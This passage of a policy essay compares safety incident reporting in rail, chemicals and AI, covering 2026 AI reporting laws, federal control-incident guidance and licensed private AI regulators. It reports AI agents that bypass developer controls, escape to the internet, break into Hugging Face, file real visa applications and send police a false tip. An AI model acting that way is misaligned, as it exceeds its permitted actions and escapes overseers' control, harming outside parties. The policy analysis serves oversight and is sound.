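Network Rail's directors attributed the ratio to introducing better gloves and banning a type of knife for stripping cables, which would prevent many small injuries but few serious ones. The ratio alone cannot rule out this innocent explanation. But in mid-2010 Network Rail reminded its staff and contractors what the law required, and reports of lost-time injuries rose to 82, from 32 in the same months of 2009. Better gloves can't explain why these reports rose while the total number of minor injuries, reportable or not, fell slightly over the same period, from 835 to 801.

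To estimate how many reports were missing, RSSB settled on a normal ratio of about three to one, after considering similar industries, the railway's own figures from before 2004, and the recovery in 2010. Maintenance and projects had recorded 854 lost-time injuries in five years and, by this estimate, failed to report another 500 to 600, or 37% to 42% of the true total. About 80% of the missing reports were from projects.

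The estimate for projects may be too high. The engineering consultancy Arup, which audited Network Rail's data for the company and its regulator, used the construction industry's ratio of two to one as the norm for this work. By that standard, projects would have been missing roughly 250 reports instead of RSSB's 480, which is still a large shortfall. But Britain's Health and Safety Executive thinks that other industries under-report minor injuries too, so two to one may be too low.

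Network Rail found far fewer missing injuries when it reviewed five years of its files, adding 76 lost-time injuries to its internal safety reports. Such a review can find misclassified injuries but not ones that nobody recorded. It also added 75 major injuries, so the count of serious injuries was not fully reliable either. If some major injuries are still missing too, the ratio understates underreporting.

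RSSB also held 81 interviews and opened a confidential reporting line. Of the 36 people who contacted the line with usable information, 31 believed under-reporting was happening. People with a complaint were more likely to call, so this is weak evidence of how common under-reporting was. RSSB learned things from the interviews that it could not have learned from ratios, including that some line managers had deliberately not told their staff about the confidential line.

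A ratio test works only where there are enough injuries to count. London Underground's track and signalling staff had 31 lost-time injuries per major injury in one year and 5 in the next. For a small contractor with one or two injuries a year, the ratio would be almost meaningless.

### Why people did not report

Some of the under-reporting was a mistake. The accident form recorded how many days a person had lost, so it missed people who came back to light duties. Managers also wrongly excluded injuries that had aggravated an old back or knee problem. But RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate.

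Some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting these accidents. Injured workers were offered money to return on light duties, which kept their absences below the threshold. Companies also lowered their accident rates by reassigning working hours from one project to another, which increased the denominator without changing the injury count.

Temporary workers did perhaps 80% of the contractors' work, mostly with no guaranteed hours. They feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an accident. Reporting could also cost their colleagues money, because everyone near an accident might have to take a drug and alcohol test and then wait up to ten days for the result without pay.

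Staff in Network Rail's own maintenance teams said managers punished people for reporting by giving them less overtime or worse shifts. They had also noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

The timing suggests that scoring contributed. Contractors' ratios were already low in 2005/06, soon after Network Rail began using accident rates to assess them. The maintenance ratio fell most clearly from 2008/09, after the league table began. But Network Rail was also reorganising repeatedly and pressing contractors to cut costs, and RSSB could not determine how much each change mattered. RSSB blamed the combination of targets and a fearful culture. It argued that targets could work in a more mature culture, but still recommended that Network Rail stop using injury rates as targets.

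RSSB found no evidence that directors had ordered anyone to hide injuries, and it did not think Network Rail's bonuses were a significant cause. No formula linked directors' bonuses to the accident rate. In 2009/10 the pay committee noted "real progress" on safety, including a 30% fall in the accident rate that was partly false, but it cut the bonuses by a fifth, mainly because workers had died. One contractor linked bonuses to accidents more directly, reducing the bonus by 10% to 15% for a single reportable accident.

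The legal duty to report injuries did not prevent this, because the employer who had to report an injury was often the contractor who might lose work by doing so. The regulator had mentioned the falling ratio in papers to Network Rail in two earlier years but had not asked for action. The law did provide the common definition and the count of serious injuries that the ratio test required.

### What Network Rail changed, and what came back

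Network Rail removed the points for reportable injuries from its league table and later abandoned the table. Arup's *AO/022 Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk Report* (2012) records that Network Rail also dropped almost all its accident-rate targets, stopped linking them to bonuses, and began checking injury ratios regularly. By 2011/12 the injury ratio for maintenance had risen to 4.5, but the ratio for projects had reached 1.6, still below the construction norm.

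The following year, Arup's *AO/038* (2013) compared six large contractors' injury records with the regulator's. Four matched, and the other two had reported more accidents than the regulator had on file. Arup also visited two small firms that supplied labour to the main contractors, and neither knew that Network Rail was trying to encourage near-miss reports. Their workers were self-employed and anxious to keep their jobs. Arup thought these workers almost never reported near misses, though it saw no direct evidence that they were hiding accidents.

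Network Rail also began to reward high counts of reports. In 2011 it received only about 1,200 reports of near misses and "close calls" (lesser hazards and incidents), according to RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture* (2012). Network Rail's *Annual report and accounts 2016* (2016) lists a 2015/16 target of 80,000 close calls, worth 3% of the bonus score. The lost-time injury rate was worth another 5%, so the link between injuries and pay had returned within four years of its abolition.

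Network Rail's target for close calls reached 205,000 in 2017/18. The number raised fell the next year. The company's *Safety Health Environment Committee Report 2019* (2019) suggested that this was not necessarily bad, since the committee would now expect better reports and "less short-term focus on numbers". *Network Rail* (2022), a circular from the rail union RMT, quotes the company as accepting that numerical targets could produce low-quality reports. Injury measures have lasted longer. Network Rail's *National Scorecard 2022 23* (2022) still included deaths and weighted injuries, and its *Directors remuneration committee report 2025* (2025) confirms that managers' performance pay still depended mainly on scorecards that included safety.

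### Evidence from other industries

The evidence on smaller rewards for workers is less clear. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that 22% of American manufacturers had schemes that rewarded workers for low injury rates. Experts told the agency that such schemes could discourage reporting, but it found only two studies that tested this, and neither found a link. Small prizes such as mugs or gift cards may give people less reason to hide an injury than a contract does.

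Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen studied bonuses at companies with major hazards for their book *Risky Rewards* (2015). They object to injury-rate bonuses because people can manipulate the figures, and because the rate mostly reflects slips and falls and is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. They would keep safety bonuses but tie them to how well managers control major hazards.

### The four tiers used by refineries and chemical plants

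The oil and chemical industries have tried to measure those hazards directly. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union in March 2007 to develop better indicators. Keim (2012), in *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention*, explains that the Board wanted some indicators for nationwide publication and others for use inside each plant. The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first issued in 2010 and now in its third edition, which divides events and indicators into four tiers:

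| Tier | What it covers | Example | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A pipe bursts and the escaping gas kills a worker | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that still exceeds a set quantity | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens to stop a vessel from bursting | Inside the plant |
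| 4 | Weaknesses in management and working practice | Inspections of safety equipment are overdue | Inside the plant |

A release counts as Tier 1 or 2 if it harms people, affects the community, damages equipment, or exceeds a threshold quantity for the material. The quantity threshold matters most here because engineers can estimate from physical evidence how much gas escaped, and a leak above the threshold is reportable even if the wind carries it away harmlessly. Under RIDDOR, by contrast, somebody had to judge whether an injured man could have done his normal job on Sunday. Companies still make the estimate themselves, so an estimate just below the threshold deserves suspicion.

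This design protects learning in the same way as the separate tracks proposed for American medicine, by keeping the most candid information out of public comparisons. But outsiders then don't see the earliest warnings. A plant whose relief valves open every week may have the same published record as one whose valves never open, until something fails. Serious releases are also rare, so comparing small plants by their yearly counts has the same problem as comparing small contractors by their injuries. Managers can also still base bonuses on Tier 3 counts that are kept inside the company.

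The people most likely to want more published had little say in how much was published. The steelworkers left the drafting committee in August 2009 because they thought its membership was unbalanced, according to a presentation by the Board (CSB). The CSB's *Status Change Summary* adds that the committee had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups, although API had invited a wide range of participants.

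## AI incident reports in 2026: disclosure, investigation and lawsuits

The chemical industry took about three years to agree on which leaks companies should publish. AI developers had no comparable agreement in July 2026. That month, OpenAI announced that some of its AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI model that can act through software, for example by running commands or filling in web forms. Anthropic, Google and Meta also said that some of their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

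The public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies their agents had broken into, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. None of the incidents became public through a mandatory report.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

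OpenAI's home state already had a reporting law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving such a model, and the law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
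2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

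A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion falls outside the first three categories. The fourth is harder to rule out because OpenAI's agents had bypassed its controls, but that category also requires deception of the developer and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. GovAI notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer is the only category of reportable incident that can include a near miss, because the others require actual harm. If a model disables a safeguard without deceiving anyone, and an engineer stops it moments before it cuts the power to a hospital, the law does not require the developer to report it.

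California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, now calls the narrower law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

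After discovering an incident, a developer has 15 days to report it under SB 53, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even with a lower threshold, a developer that monitors its models badly can learn of an incident months late and still meet the deadline. The airline example has the same weakness, since better monitoring only made the airline look worse.

### What a California report contains and who may use it

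Under SB 53, developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services on a form that must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law does not require the form to cover why the incident happened or how to prevent another, both of which NASA asks pilots about, so another developer would learn little from a report containing only the required information.

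A short report makes more sense as an alarm. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system, modelled partly on aviation and nuclear power, in which AI companies define incidents in advance and promptly notify a government agency, which could then contain the danger. The companies would improve their defences afterwards. An agency trying to contain a runaway AI agent cannot wait for a full analysis of the causes, although someone must eventually write one.

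The public cannot obtain a California report through the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. As signed in 2025, SB 53 does not bar using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. Pilots trust NASA partly because it cannot fine them, but in California the Attorney General, who may handle these reports, is also the only official who can sue developers for penalties under the act.

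Failing to report carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers must also report, but they face no fine under the act if they don't. A large developer might reasonably fear a lawsuit based on its report more than the fine.

SB 53 lets employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The company may not retaliate. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly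 updates. These rules protect employees from retaliation, but they don't protect the company from the state.

From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without the developers' names. Readers won't be able to rank developers directly from the summary, but they may be able to guess which one an incident concerns because few companies train models this large. In the same way, an aircraft type can identify an airline in a small country.

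### New York and the European Union

New York adopted the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will not cover the incidents of 2026.

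A New York report must contain the same four items as a California one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. The final New York act leaves out the whistleblower protections and third-party audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so developers' staff will have to look to other laws for protection. A New York developer will also have less time than a California one to investigate before it reports.

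The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a first report is due within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other harm.

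| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Same definition of catastrophic risk as California | Serious harm that has occurred; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

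The New York fines come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. GovAI criticizes European rules for neither requiring an outside investigation nor making developers routinely share what they learn with one another. The authorities can therefore know about a failure while a rival laboratory repeats it. Similarly, the crew of TWA flight 514 repeated a mistake that United had warned only its own pilots about.

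California and New York can both accept federal rules in place of their own. New York's new office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. California requires the federal standard to be at least roughly as strict as SB 53. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on that developer.

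### Anthropic's disclosures and the White House's demand

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company published its own analysis of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form had instead found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police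 complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that part of the delay.

Hoefer writes that around 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must report such incidents at once and promptly repair any damage. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting to the federal government.

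In mid-September 2026, no general federal law required AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. On 16 September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public. Other laws apply only in particular circumstances. For example, a company listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

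### Control incidents and control near misses

On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines two kinds of event:

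- In a **control incident**, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge.
- In a **control near miss**, no control incident occurs, but there is an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

The visa applications look like a control incident, because the model left the practice environment without being instructed to. If a firewall had stopped it from reaching the real website, the event would probably have been a control near miss. If an engineer discovered just before a test that somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet, that would probably be a control near miss too. The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed when an outsider tricks it into misbehaving, so such an event is not primarily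 a control incident.

A control incident can occur without affecting anyone outside the company, so many control incidents are near misses in the ordinary sense. A control near miss is one step further from harm than a control incident. Adding "near misses" from the federal channel to those from an aviation-style system would therefore combine different kinds of events.

The agencies have not described control incidents consistently. In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) defined them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent disables its own monitoring inside a sealed test environment, that is a control incident under the guidance but perhaps not under the press release. The guidance also leaves developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, so two laboratories with identical failures could report different totals in good faith.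 It lists severity scoring as an area for future work.

The federal practices call for much more information than SB 53 requires. Hoefer explains that developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root causes and write an after-action report. Under three of the ten practices, developers should also coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They can report both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

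Other developers could learn from reports like these, but Hoefer points out that what makes them useful also makes them dangerous to write. A candid report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. Voluntary guidance can't remove that risk by itself, because it doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or other federal regulators. The FAA could offer pilots a waiver because it controls their certificates, but NIST has no comparable power over an AI company's legal liabilities.

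The government is still working on how to share incident information. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November bulletin about the resulting report, lists incident information sharing among the activities still to come.

Nobody knows how many events a complete reporting system would record. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read so much data. The federal guidance warns against relying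 on AI monitors alone. The probability of detection in the earlier formula is unknown for AI incidents and may be low, so the number of disclosures is weak evidence of the number of events.

### The FTC's subpoenas and California's lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

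On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Two months earlier, officials had said the same breach was too minor for the state's reporting law. A company can therefore be sued over an event that officials consider below the reporting threshold.

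It is unclear whether the FTC or California used anything that the companies had volunteered. California could have taken its facts from OpenAI's own announcement of the breach or from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one of the inquiries that GovAI calls limited and voluntary. But Hugging Face also knew that somebody had broken into its systems. And a regulator with subpoena power can demand internal records whether or not a company has published anything, so a lawsuit over an event that a company disclosed may not be based on the disclosure.

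If the state's complaint depends on details that only OpenAI could have supplied, other companies have a reason to disclose fewer details. That reason is weaker if the state would have found out anyway, because OpenAI then lost little by speaking first.

There is no good evidence yet that either action has reduced reporting. Anthropic made its October disclosures after the FTC had opened its investigation but before the agency confirmed the subpoenas, so they are weak evidence either way. A fall in disclosures after November would also be hard to interpret, because developers might have become more afraid to disclose or might have secured their test environments after an embarrassing summer. The Danish and Dutch comparisons had similar weaknesses, even though they had counts from before and after, which are missing here.

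### Why companies disclose without protection

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents without any general promise of immunity. Their motives can only be inferred, but one of several plausible ones is that a company benefits from giving its own account before someone else reports the incident. Most of the publicised incidents affected an outsider who might have noticed. Hugging Face could find the intruders in its own systems, and the Philadelphia police could investigate the source of a false tip.

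Companies also face legal risks if they stay silent. Merken and Scarcella note that the FTC can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their systems by concealing known dangers. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Disclosure may therefore protect a company from a claim that it lied, even if it may also expose the company to a claim that it was careless. Anthropic had another reason to be careful, since it filed to sell shares to the public in late October and investors can sue over bad news that a company hid from them.

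These motives for disclosure are much weaker when a near miss stays inside the laboratory. If a firewall stops an agent, no victim will complain and no journalist will ask about it. Developers may behave like the European controllers who reported an incident only when somebody else might report it too. In 2026, companies disclosed some embarrassing events without protection, but mostly ones they could not be sure of keeping secret.

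### Mandatory reports and safe harbours

To close this gap, GovAI recommends that the law require near-miss reports and also cover incidents that occur during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends testing safe harbours, legal rules that protect reporters from specified consequences if they meet certain conditions, to encourage early and candid reports.

GovAI's combination of duty and protection resembles Denmark's, which was easier to enforce than most near-miss mandates because a pilot and a controller might both report the same event. An AI laboratory often has no second witness, but it has logs, and GovAI proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve. An inspector could then sample the logs and compare them with the reports, as investigators at Dallas/Fort Worth did when they replayed radar recordings. The FAA normally kept that radar data for only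 45 days. Anthropic took longer than that to notice the false tip to the police, so under a similar limit, an AI developer could delete the evidence before anyone looked for it.

Others put more weight on who controls the information. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. Critics quoted by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known nonprofits and private research organisations, including METR, to test their models and respond to incidents. They ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. But a better-known firm working by invitation would still depend on the company for access. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and following up on whether the developer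 made the changes it promised.

The main objection to safe harbours is that they would excuse negligence. Langhorne Bond objected to pilots' "blanket immunity" in 1979 for a similar reason. Southwest's disclosure of its missed inspections showed that a company and a friendly regulator can use protection to avoid fixing a dangerous problem. In California's case against OpenAI, for example, if the company could have obtained full immunity by reporting the breach first, no court would have decided whether its safeguards were adequate.

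A narrower safe harbour would avoid much of this. The law could protect reports of near misses but not of events that harmed an outsider, and it could exclude gross negligence. It could also bar the report as evidence but let people prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. Lawyers would argue about how far the protection extends, because a plaintiff could use a report to work out which logs to request. The FAA's rule on NASA reports addresses this by also protecting information derived from a report. Extending that rule to AI developers would encourage candour, but it could make some cases very hard to prove.

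Any such protection would have to bind many authorities. A California safe harbour would not stop the FTC from acting, and a promise from the FTC would not stop California or a private plaintiff. Congress could create a privilege that applied in every court, as it did for hospitals' voluntary safety reports in 2005. But the Florida Supreme Court later held that the hospital privilege did not cover records that state law required. If near-miss reports became mandatory, as GovAI proposes, a law protecting them would have to cover mandatory reports explicitly.

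The hardest case is a near miss that comes before a disaster. Suppose a developer reports three times that its agents have almost escaped through the same flaw but doesn't fix it, and a fourth agent then escapes through it and injures people. The reports are the best evidence that the company knew of the danger, but a safe harbour could keep them out of court. The law could withdraw protection when a developer leaves a reported flaw unfixed, much as the FAA can now refuse to protect an airline that keeps disclosing the same violation. That would give developers a stronger reason to fix the flaws they report, but also a reason not to report flaws they don't expect to fix.

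## Grading licensed AI regulators on precursor counts

Under current law, AI developers that report incidents report them to governments. Some scholars and legislators want to put licensed private regulators between the two. The government would then have to tell good private regulators from bad ones, and it might try to do so by counting the precursor events at the companies each one oversees. No existing law does this, so any argument about whether it would destroy voluntary reporting has to rely on other industries and economic models.

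### Why a government might count precursors

The best-known proposal is Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while the companies that have the skill don't answer to voters. They propose that the government set the outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete for clients and work out how to achieve the outcome. Clark works for Anthropic, which would presumably be one of those clients.

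The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on safety, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. The government would check their results. For example, it might audit random samples of bank transactions for money laundering. It could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a private regulator whose clients did badly. Hadfield and Clark think this could be easier than regulating companies directly, since a government might have to oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

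Results are easy to observe when accidents are common, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose one private regulator's clients have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and another's have a 5% chance. After ten years, the first has a 90% chance of a clean record and the second a 60% chance. It is more likely than not that both records will be clean, and the government will have learned almost nothing about which regulator's clients are five times as dangerous.

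Precursor events are much more common than meltdowns, so a government that counts them has several a year to work with instead of almost none. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions at American nuclear plants from 1969 to 2005. They found 262 with more than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to damage to the reactor core, and only three with more than a one-in-ten chance.

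For the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether a testing company's methods justify high confidence. They don't propose grading private regulators on precursor counts. But Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, wants them to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", and an official who takes that seriously will need some outcome to look at before a catastrophe happens.

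### What California's SB 813 does

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO has less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulator because the law doesn't let it fine developers or impose rules on them.

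The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. They have to consider six things:

1. failure to follow appropriate standards
2. material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or required disclosures
3. conflicts of interest that impair its independence
4. inadequate documentation
5. conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question
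6. lapses in cybersecurity.

These all concern what the IVO itself did, and none is a count of incidents at the companies it audits. The agency could perhaps treat a long series of incidents as a sign of incompetence, but it would still have to connect them to the IVO's conduct. Each IVO must file an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include incident figures.

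No developer has to hire an IVO. If one does and somebody later sues it over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. Without that protection, an IVO that asks awkward questions about near misses may lose the client. This could change. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the law as a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits.

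The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer to judging verifiers by results. It would make the largest AI developers hire a licensed verifier, or IVO. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection against catastrophe, unless it showed that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had failed to carry out. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

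The bill doesn't mention precursor counts either. But Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that one Commerce Department official would both receive developers' incident reports and license the IVOs. That official would already have the reports when deciding whether an IVO's clients were safe enough, so an IVO could reasonably fear being graded on them even though the bill doesn't require it.

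### Developers choosing their own referees

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under these schemes developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict verifier would risk losing business to a lenient one. The essay's preferred alternative is compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer's safety loses its own money.

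SB 813 addresses the crudest version of this problem by barring an IVO from accepting payment that depends on the result of its assessment. The bill can't stop a disappointed developer from switching to another IVO the next year. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger that private regulators will help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. They argue that governments must be willing to revoke licences, and that competitors would have a reason to expose a private regulator that cheats.

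The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the federal bill, is more optimistic. It expects verifiers to build track records, and argues that no developer will want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent and that the Commerce Department can revoke a shoddy verifier's licence. Developers would certainly prefer a fast, competent and cheap verifier, but that gives them no reason to prefer a strict one. The argument therefore depends mostly on the threat of losing the licence, and so on what the government measures.

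An insurer that raised premiums after each reported near miss would penalise reporting, just as a government grade would. But the insurer would at least have a financial reason to find out whether a client with few reports was safe or wasn't reporting its near misses.

### Who gains from a missing report

Suppose an AI agent tries to reach the open internet during a test and a firewall stops it. No law requires the developer to report this, but its private regulator asks clients to report near misses, and the government gives private regulators better grades when their clients report fewer.

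The engineer who sees the alert has little personal interest in the grade. She may want the flaw fixed, and reporting it is a good way to do that. But a report may delay a colleague's product or draw attention to a mistake in her own test. If nobody else has read the log, she can safely say nothing. She could also file the event as a software bug, which may be partly true. If she gets 50 false alarms a day, she has a reason to make the alarm less sensitive regardless of what the government counts.

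Her managers have more at stake. The report could help a plaintiff, and under this grading it would also hurt the private regulator whose approval they need. They usually decide how severe an event was, so they can rate it as less serious without hiding it. Weaker monitoring would also reduce their computing costs, but an agent that escaped unnoticed could ruin the company. Developers may therefore keep watching their models closely while telling outsiders less.

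When a client doesn't report a near miss, a private regulator keeps a satisfied customer and gets a better grade. It can lower its count further by defining near misses narrowly or by auditing less, which also saves money. It can choose clients to improve its grade, for example by dropping a developer that reports candidly. Competitors might expose this, as Hadfield and Clark hope, but that is less likely if they have all lowered their counts in the same way.

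The government should be the check on this, but the officials who license private regulators will want to show that the system works. A falling precursor count is the easiest evidence to present. If there are only two or three private regulators, officials may also be reluctant to close one, because its clients would struggle to find another. The officials would get much of the blame for a catastrophe, but it might happen years after they had left.

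Danish air traffic controllers had a reason to report their mistakes because the pilot might report them first. Under a system of licensed AI regulators, the engineer, the developer, the private regulator and the licensing official could all be better off if nobody reported the event.

### Two private regulators

Alder and Birch are two imaginary private regulators whose clients run the same number of AI agents. Alder's clients are safer, monitor their agents better and report more of what they find.

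| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| True precursor events in a year | 100 | 200 |
| Detected | 90% | 50% |
| Reported, of those detected | 80% | 30% |
| Reports | 72 | 30 |
| Events never reported | 28 | 170 |

A government that prefers low totals would give Birch the better grade, although its clients had twice as many events and left 170 of them unreported. Dividing by the number of agents wouldn't change the ranking, because both regulators have the same number.

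Alder could honestly match Birch's 30 reports by helping its clients cut their true events from 100 to about 42, which might take years of engineering. It could also reach 30 by letting the share of detected events that clients report fall from 80% to 33%, which might only require it to stop asking for reports. If Alder's managers thought they would lose their licence next year, the engineering would come too late.

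Rewarding high totals would have the same flaw as in English hospitals. Birch would match Alder's total of 72 if its clients became so dangerous that they had 480 true events (480 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 72).

Counting only the most severe events would make relabelling harder but make the count depend more on luck. If a private regulator's clients average five severe events a year, and these occur independently, the total will be three or fewer, or seven or more, in about half the years. Officials could easily mistake these swings for changes in safety.

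### When people report despite a penalty

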